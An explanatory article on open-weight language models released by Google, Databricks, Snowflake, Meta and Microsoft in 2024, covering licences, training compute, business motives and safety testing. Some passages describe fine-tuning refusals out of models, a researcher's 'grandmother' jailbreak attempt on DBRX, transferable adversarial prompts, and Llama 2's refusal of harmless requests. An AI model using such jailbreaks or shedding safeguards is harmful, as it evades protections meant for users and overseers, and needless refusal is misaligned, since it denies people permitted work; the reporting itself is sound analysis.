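# Open-weight AI models released by large companies, February to June 2024

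## What open weights are, and where things stood at the start of 2024

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run. The download contains the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers it learned in training and which determine what it writes in reply to a given text. Most people know language models as closed models, which outsiders can use only through a service such as ChatGPT. The customer sends a request to the developer's computers and gets an answer back, but the weights stay on those computers.

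Between February and June 2024, Google, Databricks, Meta, Microsoft, Snowflake and Nvidia each published the weights of language models. The releases differed widely in size, licence and what each company withheld, and they added to a debate about whether publishing weights is safe.

### What the holder gains and the developer loses

The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, has 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 140 gigabytes, so the whole model fits on a portable hard drive. Someone with that file and enough hardware can run the model without sending any data to anyone else. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out how much this matters in healthcare and finance, where the data is often too sensitive to hand to a third party.

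The holder can also change the model. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on a smaller set of examples, such as a law firm's contracts or text in a language that the developer neglected. Some users instead store the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on a cheaper machine.

Users can also change or remove protections against misuse. A closed service can check requests and answers with separate filtering software, but someone running the weights themselves can leave that software out. Only the model's own refusals then remain. Developers often publish a base model, which has had only its main training on text, together with an instruct model, which they have trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The base model lacks this further training, and users can fine-tune the refusals out of the instruct model.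 Kapoor and colleagues note that a similar problem arises when the developer of a closed model sells fine-tuning, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.5 by January 2024. However, OpenAI sets the terms of that fine-tuning and can stop offering it.

The file also doesn't expire, whereas developers of closed models regularly retire old versions, after which nobody can repeat an experiment that relied on them. In *Gemma*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) counted protection from unwanted updates among the biggest benefits of running your own model, since an update can break prompts that took a long time to get right. He was therefore not pleased that the terms of Gemma, Google's open-weight model of February 2024, required users to make "reasonable efforts" to run the latest version. It is hard to see how Google could check whether users complied. Some older licences turned out to contain the same wording.

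Each of these freedoms reduces the developer's control. A copy of the model may run on a private machine, on rented cloud servers or with a specialised host such as Together or Amazon Bedrock. A specialised host knows which model its customers are using and could help with monitoring. On private machines and rented servers, the developer by default gets no logs and cannot see how the model is used. It cannot tighten a filter when a new kind of abuse appears, replace existing copies with a corrected version, or recall the model. Meta intended the first version of Llama only for researchers, but the weights leaked, according to VentureBeat.

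*Gemma* (2024), Google's technical report on that model, says that Google could not prevent "bad actors" from fine-tuning it, that it lacked the layer of filtering available behind an online service, and that the release was irreversible. A developer therefore has to finish its safety work before publication. According to *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta also trained a 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 but held it back because there wasn't enough time to red-team it sufficiently, that is, to try to make it misbehave. Meta could have launched a closed model and patched it later.

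### Open weights and open source

People often call all such models "open source", but Google called Gemma an "open model" because its terms prohibited harmful uses. Google's *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024) explains that "open source" has a fixed meaning in software, where the licence must allow people to redistribute and modify the program and may not discriminate among them. Open models, in Google's usage, come with free access to the weights, but their terms of use, redistribution and ownership of altered versions vary from model to model.

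Meta was less careful and called Llama 2 open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the definition, asked for a correction. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, OSI said Meta had confused the term with "resources available to some users under some conditions". OSI argues that the restrictions matter because nobody knows in advance what a technology will be good for, even though few people want to defend most of the uses that Meta banned. Linux, for example, ended up in medical devices and aeroplanes. Meta's policy excludes work on critical infrastructure and controlled substances, where a language model might do some good. Meta kept using the phrase for Llama 3, and OSI objected again in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*.

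Even under a perfect licence, weights alone don't show how a model was made. They resemble a finished program, which a user can run and alter, more than the source code a programmer would need to rebuild it. Researchers need the training data to find out whether it caused a model's biases, or whether it included test questions that inflated the model's scores. Kapoor and colleagues observe that developers of open models don't commonly release this data. *OLMoE* (2024) lists what the developers of several open-weight models published. Snowflake, for instance, released Arctic's weights under a true open-source licence and described its training data, but released neither the data nor the code.

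### Two kinds of licence

Some developers use a standard software licence, usually Apache 2.0 or MIT, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the model if they keep the copyright and licence notices. The French start-up Mistral released its Mixtral model under Apache 2.0. Other developers write their own terms, which typically ban certain uses and sometimes certain users.

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* restricts both who may use the model and what they may use it for. The banned uses include weapons, fraud, malware and the unlicensed practice of medicine or law. Any company that had more than 700 million monthly users in June 2023, the month before the release, needs a separate licence, which Meta may refuse (Fortune, 2023). Nobody may use Llama 2 or its output to improve a different language model, which rules out the popular practice of using a good model to write training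 text for other models, known as synthetic data. A user who breaks the terms can lose the licence and must then delete the files. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, told Fortune that Meta seemed to want "a little bit of control" over who used the model and for what.

Google's terms for Gemma also ban certain uses. But Kahn (2024) reported in *Google unveils new family of open-source AI models called Gemma* that they contain no restriction aimed at competitors, while Meta's terms would keep its Big Tech rivals from using Llama 2.

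*Gemma* reports that Google's researchers could not test Llama 2, the obvious rival, "due to restrictive licensing", so they copied the scores that Meta had published. For one test of truthfulness they had no usable score, because Meta had measured it differently. They name no clause, but the 700-million-user limit in Meta's licence is the likely reason. Mistral, which was nowhere near the limit, had re-run every benchmark on Llama 2 itself, according to *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024). Terms like Meta's evidently restrain a company with a legal department, but a fraudster can ignore them without Meta noticing.

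### Why a company would give a model away

Once the weights are public, anyone the licence permits can offer the same model as a service, so the developer can hardly charge much for access. It has to benefit in some other way, most simply by selling something people need in order to use the model. A cloud company can rent out servers, a chip maker such as Nvidia can sell hardware, and companies such as Databricks and Snowflake, which store and process their customers' data, can sell tools for connecting a model to that data.

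Google followed a dual strategy, keeping its strongest models, Gemini, closed and charging for them while publishing the weights of its Gemma models for free. Tris Warkentin, a product director at Google DeepMind, told Kahn that programmers were already combining the two kinds of model and paying for a closed one only where they needed its extra abilities. Google hoped these programmers would use its cloud, since keeping both models and the data on one cloud avoids the delays and errors caused by moving data between clouds.

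Meta had no cloud business, and advertising brought in $38.7 billion of its $40.1 billion revenue in the last quarter of 2023. On 1 February 2024, in Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2024), its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained to investors why it released its models openly. He said that outside developers found flaws in published models and made them cheaper to run, which saved Meta money too. If the industry standardised on Llama, Meta could build other people's innovations into its products more easily. Openness also helped with recruiting, because researchers wanted to work on systems that many people would use. Other open models would exist anyway, he said, and Meta's advantage lay in its products and data, which it kept to itself. By November 2024, according to Fortune (2024), Llama powered the assistant in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and the text-writing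 tools that Meta offers to advertisers.

Much of this is plausible, although Zuckerberg was speaking on an earnings call, where executives have reason to justify large expenses. His list of benefits leaves out the pressure on competitors. OpenAI sold access to its models and Meta did not, so a free model that is nearly as good limits what OpenAI can charge without reducing Meta's sales. His case also assumes, as he said explicitly, that the model is "general infrastructure" and that the money comes from what Meta builds on top of it. A company that came to see the model itself as the product would have much less reason to give it away.

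### The field in January 2024

At the start of 2024 the best models were closed: OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Llama 2, the best-known open-weight model, came in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Touvron and colleagues acknowledged "a large gap" between the largest and GPT-4. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Llama 2 70B scored 68.9%, about the same as the older GPT-3.5 (70.0%) but below GPT-4 (86.4%). It was well behind both in programming, scoring 29.9% on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5 and 67.0% for GPT-4.

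Mistral narrowed the gap in December 2023 with Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains eight sub-networks, called experts. For every token (a piece of text, often part of a word), a small router picks two experts and adds their outputs, weighted by the router's score for each. Mixtral has 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion, called the active parameters, for any given token. Jiang and colleagues found that it matched or beat Llama 2 70B on almost every benchmark with about a fifth of the active parameters. Using only some of the parameters for each token saves computation but not memory, because all 47 billion must still be loaded.

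Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two models, gives a rough picture of the field. Jiang and colleagues reproduce its ratings from 22 December 2023, some of which were:

| Model | Rating | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 1243 | Proprietary |
| Claude 1 | 1149 | Proprietary |
| Mixtral Instruct | 1121 | Apache 2.0 |
| Claude 2.1 | 1117 | Proprietary |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (June 2023) | 1117 | Proprietary |
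| Gemini Pro | 1111 | Proprietary |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 1077 | Llama 2 Community |

A lead of 122 points means that voters should prefer GPT-4-Turbo to Mixtral about two times in three. The four-point differences in the middle of the table mean very little. The best open-weight model was now rated about the same as the closed companies' second-tier models. Meta was already training Llama 3.

Scores show how good a model is. For how much work went into it, researchers use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) spent on training, and they estimate it with a simple rule:

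training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). As a token passes forward through the model, each parameter accounts for about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each weight, takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token. The estimate leaves out the computation that relates tokens to one another, which is a small share of the total unless the model processes very long texts at once.

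Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. As a check, Meta also reported 1.72 million hours of chip time for this model, which implies about 136 trillion operations per second on each chip. That is a little under half the chip's rated maximum of 312 trillion, a believable rate for a large training run. For a mixture of experts such as Mixtral, only the active parameters count, as *Hugging Carbon* (2026) sets out. Training Mixtral would therefore take about 7.8 × 10²² FLOP per trillion tokens. Counting all 47 billion parameters would give 2.8 × 10²³, which is more than three times too much.

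Governments had begun to use the same measure. President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 used a cutoff of 10²⁶ operations, about 120 times the figure for Llama 2 70B. Section 4.6 of the order also required a public consultation on powerful models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, opened the consultation on 21 February 2024, the day Google released Gemma. NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) set a deadline of 27 March for comments. It included questions about how long an open model takes to catch up with a closed one, and whether anyone can regain control of weights that are already out. NTIA eventually found too little evidence to justify restrictions.

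## February to April 2024: Gemma, DBRX and Snowflake Arctic

### Gemma

Google released Gemma on 21 February 2024 in two sizes, 2B and 7B, each with a base model and an instruct model. The parameter counts in *Gemma* add up to about 2.5 billion and 8.5 billion, more than the names suggest. Part of the difference comes from the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. Google trained Gemma mainly on English but took the tokenizer from Gemini, which handles many languages. Its vocabulary therefore has 256,000 entries, and the model needs a row of parameters for each one. In Gemma 7B, these rows take up 0.8 billion parameters.

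Google trained the smaller model on 3 trillion tokens and the larger on 6 trillion, three times as many as Meta used for Llama 2. The text came from web pages, code and mathematics, and Google raised the share of high-quality text towards the end of training. Training Gemma 7B took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, estimated at six operations per parameter per token. That is more than a third of the figure for Llama 2 70B, which is eight times as large. A bigger model trained on less text would probably have scored higher with the same computation, but it wouldn't have run on a laptop.

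To make the instruct models, Google first fine-tuned the base models on example prompts and answers, some of them synthetic. It then used reinforcement learning from human feedback. People chose the better of two answers, and Google trained a separate model to predict their choices, then adjusted Gemma towards answers that this model rated highly. Google had used much the same method for Gemini.

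Gemma 7B scored 64.3% on MMLU, compared with 62.5% for Mistral 7B and 54.8% for Llama 2 13B. When Hugging Face ran the test itself, Gemma's lead over Mistral was only 0.4 points (64.6% against 64.2%). Gemma had a larger lead on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, where it scored 46.4% to Mistral's 35.4%. Hugging Face's own run showed a similar gap.

Google hoped Gemma would help its cloud division, which had only recently become profitable (Reuters, *Google releases 'open' AI models after Meta*, 2024). Google's launch post, *Gemma*, offered first-time cloud customers $300 in credits and let researchers apply for a share of up to $500,000.

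### Gemma's safety tests and terms

Google applied a stricter standard to Gemma than to its closed models when it evaluated the risk of abuse. Warkentin told Kahn that the safety testing was more extensive than for Gemini. The tests covered whether Gemma could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether it could copy itself and keep running without human help, known as autonomous replication.

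Google published almost nothing about how Gemma did on these tests. Google's *Model Page* (2024) reports that the results for "large-scale harms" fell within acceptable thresholds under internal policies, but gives neither the thresholds nor the scores. Outsiders cannot tell whether Gemma failed every dangerous task or came close to the thresholds. Failing every task is much more likely, since Gemma 7B solved only 32% of the short programming exercises in HumanEval.

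The published safety results come from human raters, who compared answers from Gemma and Mistral 7B Instruct to about 400 prompts that tested basic safety. *Gemma* reports a win rate of 63.5% for Gemma 7B, but that figure is for version 1.1, a later update. Version 1.0 had a win rate of 58%. Both figures count a tie as half a win. Version 1.1 won outright 51.5% of the time, tied 23.9% and lost 24.6%.

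Gemma's results on automated tests were less favorable. BBQ is a set of questions about people from different social groups. In half of them, the text doesn't contain the answer, and a model that names someone anyway may be relying on a stereotype. Mistral got 97.5% of these right, while Gemma 7B got 92.5% in version 1.0 and 86.1% in version 1.1. On the half where the text does contain the answer, the update raised Gemma's score from 72.0% to 85.1%. The update seems to have made Gemma more willing to answer, whether or not the text contained the answer.

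Google also checked whether Gemma repeats its training data. Researchers took 10,000 documents from each part of the data, gave the base model the first 50 tokens of each, and looked for cases where its next 50 tokens matched the original exactly. They found no memorised text in the most sensitive category of personal data, but their software classed some memorised text as personal. The software produces many false alarms because it flags patterns such as email addresses regardless of context.

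In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used an open model's weights to generate prompts that overcame its safeguards, and found that the same prompts also worked on most closed models. Kahn suggested that such attacks might transfer even more easily from Gemma to Gemini because the two share design features.

The licence allows commercial use by organisations of any size. Under Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* of 1 April 2024, anyone who passes on Gemma or an altered version must bind the recipient to the same restrictions on use. Google lets people train other models on synthetic data from Gemma, which Meta forbade for Llama 2, but a model trained this way to perform like Gemma falls under Gemma's terms. The April terms no longer require people to use the latest version of Gemma, a duty that Willison (2024) had disliked at launch. Google kept the right to restrict use "remotely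 or otherwise" if it reasonably suspects a violation, though it has no obvious way to restrict a copy stored on a user's own computer.

Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* bans crime, malware, spam, harassment and sexual chatbots. It also bans automated decisions that affect people's rights or well-being in areas such as lending, hiring and insurance, which could exclude many legitimate businesses. Another clause bans attempts to get around safety filters or deliberately make Gemma break the policy. Read literally, this covers red-teaming by outside researchers, even though Google published the base models partly to encourage safety research.

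### How a mixture of experts works

Gemma is a dense model, so every token passes through all the parameters in the model's layers. DBRX and Arctic, like Mixtral, are mixture-of-experts models.

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The first, called attention, moves information between tokens, so that the representation of "it" can take in something from the noun it refers to. The second, the feed-forward network, processes each token separately and usually holds most of the parameters. The experts are several such networks side by side in one layer, with the same shape but different weights. In DBRX, which has 16 of them per layer, a token goes through these steps:

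1. Attention updates the token's vector, the list of numbers that represents it at this point in the model.
2. The router, a small grid of learned weights, turns the vector into 16 scores, one for each expert.
3. The layer keeps the four highest scores and converts them into proportions that add up to one.
4. The four chosen experts each process the vector. The other twelve do no work for this token.
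5. The layer adds up the four results in those proportions and passes the sum on to the next layer, which has its own router and experts.

If *x* is the vector, *E*ᵢ(*x*) the result from expert *i* and *s*ᵢ its score, then the output is

*y* = Σ *g*ᵢ *E*ᵢ(*x*), where *g*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ)

and both sums run over the four chosen experts only. Scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0, for instance, give proportions of about 53%, 20%, 20% and 7%.

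The word "expert" is a little misleading, because nobody assigns the experts a subject. SiliconANGLE's *Databricks open-sources its own large language model, DBRX* (2024) describes each expert as proficient in a specific aspect of the task, but the router and the experts learn together during training, and the resulting division of labour is often hard to interpret. When Jiang and colleagues examined which experts Mixtral's router selected, they found little sign of specialisation by topic. The router seemed to respond more to the form of the text, such as the indentation in computer code.

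### DBRX

Databricks released DBRX on 27 March 2024. The team behind it came from MosaicML, a start-up that Databricks had bought the year before. Databricks' *Introducing DBRX* gives the model's size as 132 billion parameters, of which 36 billion are active for any token. Each token uses a quarter of the experts plus everything outside them, so the experts must hold about 128 billion parameters and the rest of the model about 4 billion.

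Mixtral also uses a quarter of its experts, two out of eight. Databricks divided the same share more finely, which gives the router more choices:

- DBRX: (16 × 15 × 14 × 13) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 1,820 possible sets of four experts
- Mixtral: (8 × 7) / (2 × 1) = 28 possible pairs

Databricks advertised "65x" more combinations because 1,820 is 65 times 28. The figure compares the number of options in a layer and doesn't measure the model's quality. Databricks reported that the finer division improved quality but didn't publish an experiment showing by how much.

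Databricks was more forthcoming about its data. It trained a dense 7-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens of the DBRX data and compared it with MPT-7B, its similarly sized model from May 2023, which was also trained on 1 trillion tokens. On the Gauntlet, Databricks' collection of more than 30 tests, the new model scored 39.0% and MPT-7B scored 30.9%. The new model reached 32.1% even with half as many tokens, so Databricks estimated that the new data was at least twice as good per token. It acknowledged that a better tokenizer may account for some of this.

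The evidence for the mixture-of-experts design itself is weaker. A smaller relative of DBRX, with 6.6 billion active parameters, slightly outscored Llama 2 13B using 1.7 times less training compute. But Databricks trained it on its own improved data, which Llama 2 didn't have, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the design from that of the data.

Databricks trained the full model on 12 trillion tokens of text and code, using 3,072 Nvidia H100 chips. The main work, from training to red-teaming, took three months. Training compute was about 6 × (36 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) = 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times that of Llama 2 70B. SiliconANGLE put the cost at $10 million. Running the model takes at least four H100s, because all 132 billion parameters have to be in memory.

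Databricks compared DBRX Instruct with Mixtral, with Grok-1, an open-weight model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and with GPT-3.5:

| Test | DBRX Instruct | Mixtral Instruct | Grok-1 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam in 57 subjects) | 73.7% | 71.4% | 73.0% | 70.0% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 70.1% | 54.8% | 63.2% | 48.1% |

DBRX was clearly the best of these at programming and slightly ahead on general knowledge. Databricks claimed that it "surpasses GPT-3.5", but noted in a footnote that the GPT-3.5 scores came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and described an older version. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, Databricks found that the then-current GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.58 and DBRX 8.39. In Interconnects' *DBRX*, Nathan Lambert called DBRX the best open model in absolute terms but thought that Mixtral, with about a third of the active parameters, was probably still the most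 efficient.

The DBRX licence closely follows Llama 2's. Ollama, a tool for running models locally, reproduces the text on its download page, *dbrx:132b*. The licence forbids using DBRX or its output to improve any other language model, and companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission. It also includes an acceptable use policy, requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, and reserves the same right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" that Google claimed. Lambert found such restrictive terms surprising. He knew people at MosaicML who did not want the ban on training other models, and suspected that it came from "elsewhere in the supply chain".

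A 700-million-user limit makes sense for Meta, which competes with other social networks. Its benefit to Databricks, which sells data processing to businesses, is less clear. Databricks may have copied a licence that lawyers already knew.

Databricks wanted to sell the process it had used to build DBRX. Customers could train a similar model from scratch on Databricks' systems, continue training from one of its saved versions, or pay to use DBRX as a service. Its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, told journalists that the most valuable data is inside companies and that AI had largely lacked access to it. According to SiliconANGLE, Databricks hoped an open model would encourage customers to leave commercial alternatives. Lambert described a good model as "the best lead generator for a growing business", since it proves that the company's training service works. On that view, sales of the training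 service could cover the cost of DBRX even if nobody paid to use the model.

DBRX's safety is difficult to judge because the launch post lists red-teaming among the steps in building the model but gives no results. In the model card for the base version, *dbrx base*, Databricks warns of inaccurate, biased or offensive output and recommends that users do further safety testing for their own application.

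Lambert tried some of the simplest tricks for getting DBRX to ignore its training, such as claiming that his grandmother used to teach him to make bombs for the family coal mine. The online demo refused every time, in the same words. He suspected a separate filter, and one of the people who had led the fine-tuning confirmed that the demo had one, which was not part of the downloadable weights. Lambert advised anyone building on DBRX to repeat the test on the model itself, because the demo gave a misleading impression of how reliably the model refused.

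### Arctic

Snowflake, Databricks' main rival in business data, released Arctic on 24 April 2024. It took the idea of many small experts much further. Snowflake combined a dense model of 10 billion parameters, which processes every token, with 128 experts of 3.66 billion parameters each. The router picks two experts, and the model adds their output to that of the dense part:

- Total: 10 + 128 × 3.66 ≈ 480 billion parameters
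- Active: 10 + 2 × 3.66 ≈ 17 billion parameters

Arctic uses less than 4% of its parameters for each token, compared with 27% for DBRX. Its experts can be paired in 8,128 ways, more than four times the number of combinations possible in DBRX. Snowflake's researchers believed that quality depended mainly on the number of experts, the total number of parameters and the number of possible expert combinations.

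The experts are spread across many chips, so each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its two experts and back, and the chips can waste a lot of time waiting. The dense part helps because it doesn't need the experts' results, so the chips can work on it while the data is in transit.

Snowflake trained the model in three stages. The first stage used one trillion tokens and focused on general skills such as common-sense reasoning. The next two, of 1.5 trillion and one trillion tokens, focused on skills Snowflake's customers wanted, including coding and SQL, the language for querying databases. Snowflake had found in hundreds of small experiments that models learned these harder skills effectively late in training.

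With so few active parameters and only 3.5 trillion tokens, Arctic took remarkably little computation for its size:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 8.5 billion | 8.5 billion | 6 trillion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Arctic | 480 billion | 17 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.6 × 10²³ |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ |
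| DBRX | 132 billion | 36 billion | 12 trillion | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |

By this estimate, Arctic needed only slightly more computation than Gemma 7B. The estimate also supports Snowflake's claims that DBRX used seven times as much computation as Arctic and that Meta's new Llama 3 70B used 17 times as much.

Snowflake said the training compute cost under $2 million for less than 3,000 chip-weeks, or about $4 per chip per hour, which is a believable price for rented hardware. The figure leaves out salaries, and Snowflake didn't say whether it includes the hundreds of small experiments. Despite the low training cost, Arctic needs expensive hardware to run. At one byte per parameter, half the usual precision, it takes up about 480 gigabytes. It just fits on one server with several top-end chips, and Snowflake expected to need two servers to handle many users at once.

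Snowflake led its results with its own measure, "enterprise intelligence", which averages a model's scores for coding (itself the average of two tests), writing SQL queries and following instructions. VentureBeat's *Snowflake launches Arctic* gives Arctic's scores as 64.3%, 79% and 52.4%, which average about 65%. Llama 3 70B had the same average, and Mixtral 8x22B, Mistral's larger new model, had 70%. So Arctic didn't score highest even on Snowflake's own measure, though it came close with far less training.

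Arctic did worse on general knowledge. In its technical post, Snowflake conceded that Arctic's MMLU score was lower than those of recent top models, and attributed this to a small training budget, since MMLU scores rise steadily with training compute. Yet in a press release the same day, Snowflake (2024) claimed "leading performance" on MMLU. The technical post is more believable, and the journalist Anirban Ghoshal also reported that Arctic trailed Llama 3 70B and many other models on this test.

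In TechTarget's *Snowflake targets enterprise AI with launch of Arctic LLM*, Snowflake's head of AI, Baris Gultekin, defended the priorities by saying that customers wanted models that did well with "enterprise knowledge" rather than world knowledge. This is reasonable for a company whose customers mostly want to query their own databases. But Snowflake supplied all the figures and offered no independent tests, and an average of public benchmarks can't show how well a model works on a particular company's tables. Mike Finley of the analytics company Answer Rocket advised businesses to try Arctic on their own work.

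Unlike Google and Databricks, Snowflake used a standard open-source licence, Apache 2.0, for both the base and the instruct model, so anyone may use Arctic's output to train a competing model. Snowflake also published its fine-tuning method and promised a month of daily articles on how it had built Arctic. Its slogan "truly open" was still somewhat exaggerated, since the European Open Source AI Index's *Snowflake Arctic* describes the published training code as sparse.

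Snowflake's business reason was similar to Databricks'. Snowflake offered Arctic through Cortex, its own AI service, where customers could use the model without moving their data out of Snowflake's systems. Its chief executive, Sridhar Ramaswamy, told reporters that the "dream" was to let business users talk directly to their data. VentureBeat also saw the launch as an attempt to keep up with Databricks, which had moved into AI earlier. A permissive licence was an easy way to stand out, and it cost Snowflake little if its revenue came from storing and processing data.

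Neither the technical post nor the press release reports any safety tests. Snowflake's licence, Apache 2.0, has no list of prohibited uses, unlike the licences Google and Databricks used.

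## April to June 2024: Llama 3, Phi-3 and Nemotron-4 340B

### Llama 3

On 18 April 2024, Meta released Llama 3 in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters, each as a base and an instruct model. Both sizes are dense models with a fairly conventional design. Meta trained them on more than 15 trillion tokens of publicly available text, seven times as much as it had used for Llama 2, with four times as much code (Meta, 2024). It also used Llama 2 to generate examples that trained its filtering software to distinguish good text from bad. Meta disclosed little else about the data mix, so Hugging Face's staff could only guess in *Welcome Llama 3* that more careful selection was a big factor in the improvement.

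In its model card, Meta reports that Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 82.0% on MMLU and 81.7% on HumanEval. Both scores were more than eight points above those of DBRX, released three weeks earlier. At its launch in 2023, GPT-4 had scored higher on MMLU but lower on HumanEval, and OpenAI had improved it since.

The 8B model is the more unusual of the two because Meta trained it on far more text than the standard advice recommends. With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot, and the split that gives the best model is called compute-optimal. DeepMind researchers published the usual rule for this split in 2022, and it recommends about 200 billion tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters. Meta used 75 times as many and found that the model kept improving by roughly the same amount each time the data doubled.

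Training Llama 3 8B took about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. At the compute-optimal ratio of 25 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a model of about 69 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens, which is close to Llama 2 70B.

A 69-billion-parameter model trained on Meta's new data would probably have been better, but it would have needed nearly nine times as much computation per token as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. A developer pays for that computation every time the model generates a token, whereas it pays for training only once. Meta put Llama 3 straight into its own assistant, where the savings from using a smaller model add up quickly.

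The Llama 3 8B base model was modestly worse than Llama 2 70B in Meta's own tests. It scored 66.6% on MMLU, compared with 69.7% for the larger model, and fell further behind on TriviaQA, a quiz of general facts, with 78.5% against 87.5%.

The 8B model's small size also helps people who download the weights. Hugging Face found that it needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, which a high-end gaming card has, or about 7 gigabytes if the user stores each weight in 4 bits. Fine-tuning it on a small set of example conversations took about four hours on a single data-centre chip.

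The 70B model cost much more to train. Meta reports using 6.4 million hours of chip time, which would cost about $26 million at $4 an hour, the rate implied by Snowflake's figures for Arctic. Meta also used more than 10 million human-annotated examples to turn the two base models into instruct models.

Meta said it aimed to match the best closed models, but its human evaluation didn't test whether it had. Annotators compared the 70B model's answers to 1,800 prompts with those of Claude Sonnet, Mistral Medium and GPT-3.5, none of which was its developer's strongest model. Meta sensibly withheld the prompts from the teams building Llama 3 so that they couldn't tune the model to them.

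A third model, with over 400 billion parameters, was still in training in April, when Meta published preliminary scores for it. Meta released it in July with 405 billion parameters, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes.

### Llama 3's safety testing and licence

Meta released three safety tools with the models. Llama Guard 2 is a version of Llama 3 8B that classifies prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. Code Shield filters out insecure code that a model writes. CyberSecEval 2 is a set of tests that measure, among other things, how well a model can carry out cyberattacks and how easily hidden instructions can hijack it.

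Meta recommended that developers check everything going into and coming out of Llama 3. A company running a customer-service chatbot has good reason to follow this advice, but someone who wants to misuse the model can leave out the filtering tools because they are separate from it.

Meta tested the model itself for several kinds of serious misuse. For chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, it tested the model's answers repeatedly during training, then brought in outside experts for an "uplift test" to assess whether the model made misuse easier than it already was with a web search. Web search is a good baseline because the comparison measures marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do. But Meta published no results from the test and didn't specify in the model card whether the experts tried a version without refusals, which is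 the version a determined user would have.

Meta reports that Llama 3 was about as safe as models of similar coding ability, or safer, in cybersecurity tests. These measured how often it suggested insecure code and how often it agreed to help with an attack. Experts also tested for risks to children. All the testing was in English, although more than 5% of the training data was in other languages.

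Meta also tried to make Llama 3 refuse less. Developers had complained that Llama 2 turned down harmless requests, and Meta reports that Llama 3 is "significantly less likely" to do so.

Llama 3's licence keeps Llama 2's main limits. Companies that already had more than 700 million users when Llama 3 came out need Meta's permission to use it, but a start-up that passes that number later doesn't. The licence also bans using the model's output to improve other language models. Meta dropped that ban with Llama 3.1 in July, according to *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024). Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* again prohibits many uses, including military work.

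Under a new requirement in the licence, anyone who distributes a product using Llama 3 must display "Built with Meta Llama 3", and any model built from it must have a name beginning with "Llama 3". This gives Meta free advertising and places little burden on most users. People must also accept the licence before they can inspect the model, according to the European Open Source AI Index.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Databricks and Snowflake agreed to offer Llama 3 on their platforms, even though most of them had just released open-weight models of their own or were about to. They could charge for the servers no matter which model a customer chose.

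### Phi-3: a small model with selected data

Meta made a small model good by training it on a very large amount of text, and Microsoft tried to do the same by choosing the text more carefully. Microsoft's researchers published their report on Phi-3 on 22 April 2024, and the company launched Phi-3-mini, an instruct model with 3.8 billion parameters, the next day.

According to Microsoft's *Tiny but mighty*, the idea began when Ronen Eldan, a Microsoft researcher, was reading bedtime stories to his daughter and wondered how much a model could learn from words a four-year-old knows. His team drew up a list of 3,000 words and had a large language model write millions of short stories, each using one noun, one verb and one adjective from the list. Models with only about 10 million parameters, trained on these stories, wrote fluent, grammatical stories. For the first Phi model, the researchers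 applied the same idea to textbook-like material, repeatedly filtering the synthetic text.

Phi-3-mini's training, as *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) describes it, had two phases:

1. The model learned general knowledge and language mostly from web pages, which Microsoft had filtered heavily by "educational level".
2. It then trained on an even more strictly filtered selection of those pages, mixed with synthetic data that taught logical reasoning and various specialised skills.

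The filter removed accurate text as well as bad text. For example, the result of a particular Premier League match might be useful to a very large model, but Microsoft excluded such facts to free more of the small model's limited capacity for reasoning.

Microsoft trained Phi-3-mini on 3.3 trillion tokens, which implies about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a tenth of the computation for Llama 3 8B. It still scored 69% on MMLU in Microsoft's tests, ahead of Llama 3 8B (66.5%) and just behind GPT-3.5 (71.4%). Meta reported 68.4% for Llama 3 8B, however, so the two small models were probably about equal on this test. Microsoft didn't publish the training data, so outsiders can't check how closely the synthetic part resembles the questions in tests like MMLU.

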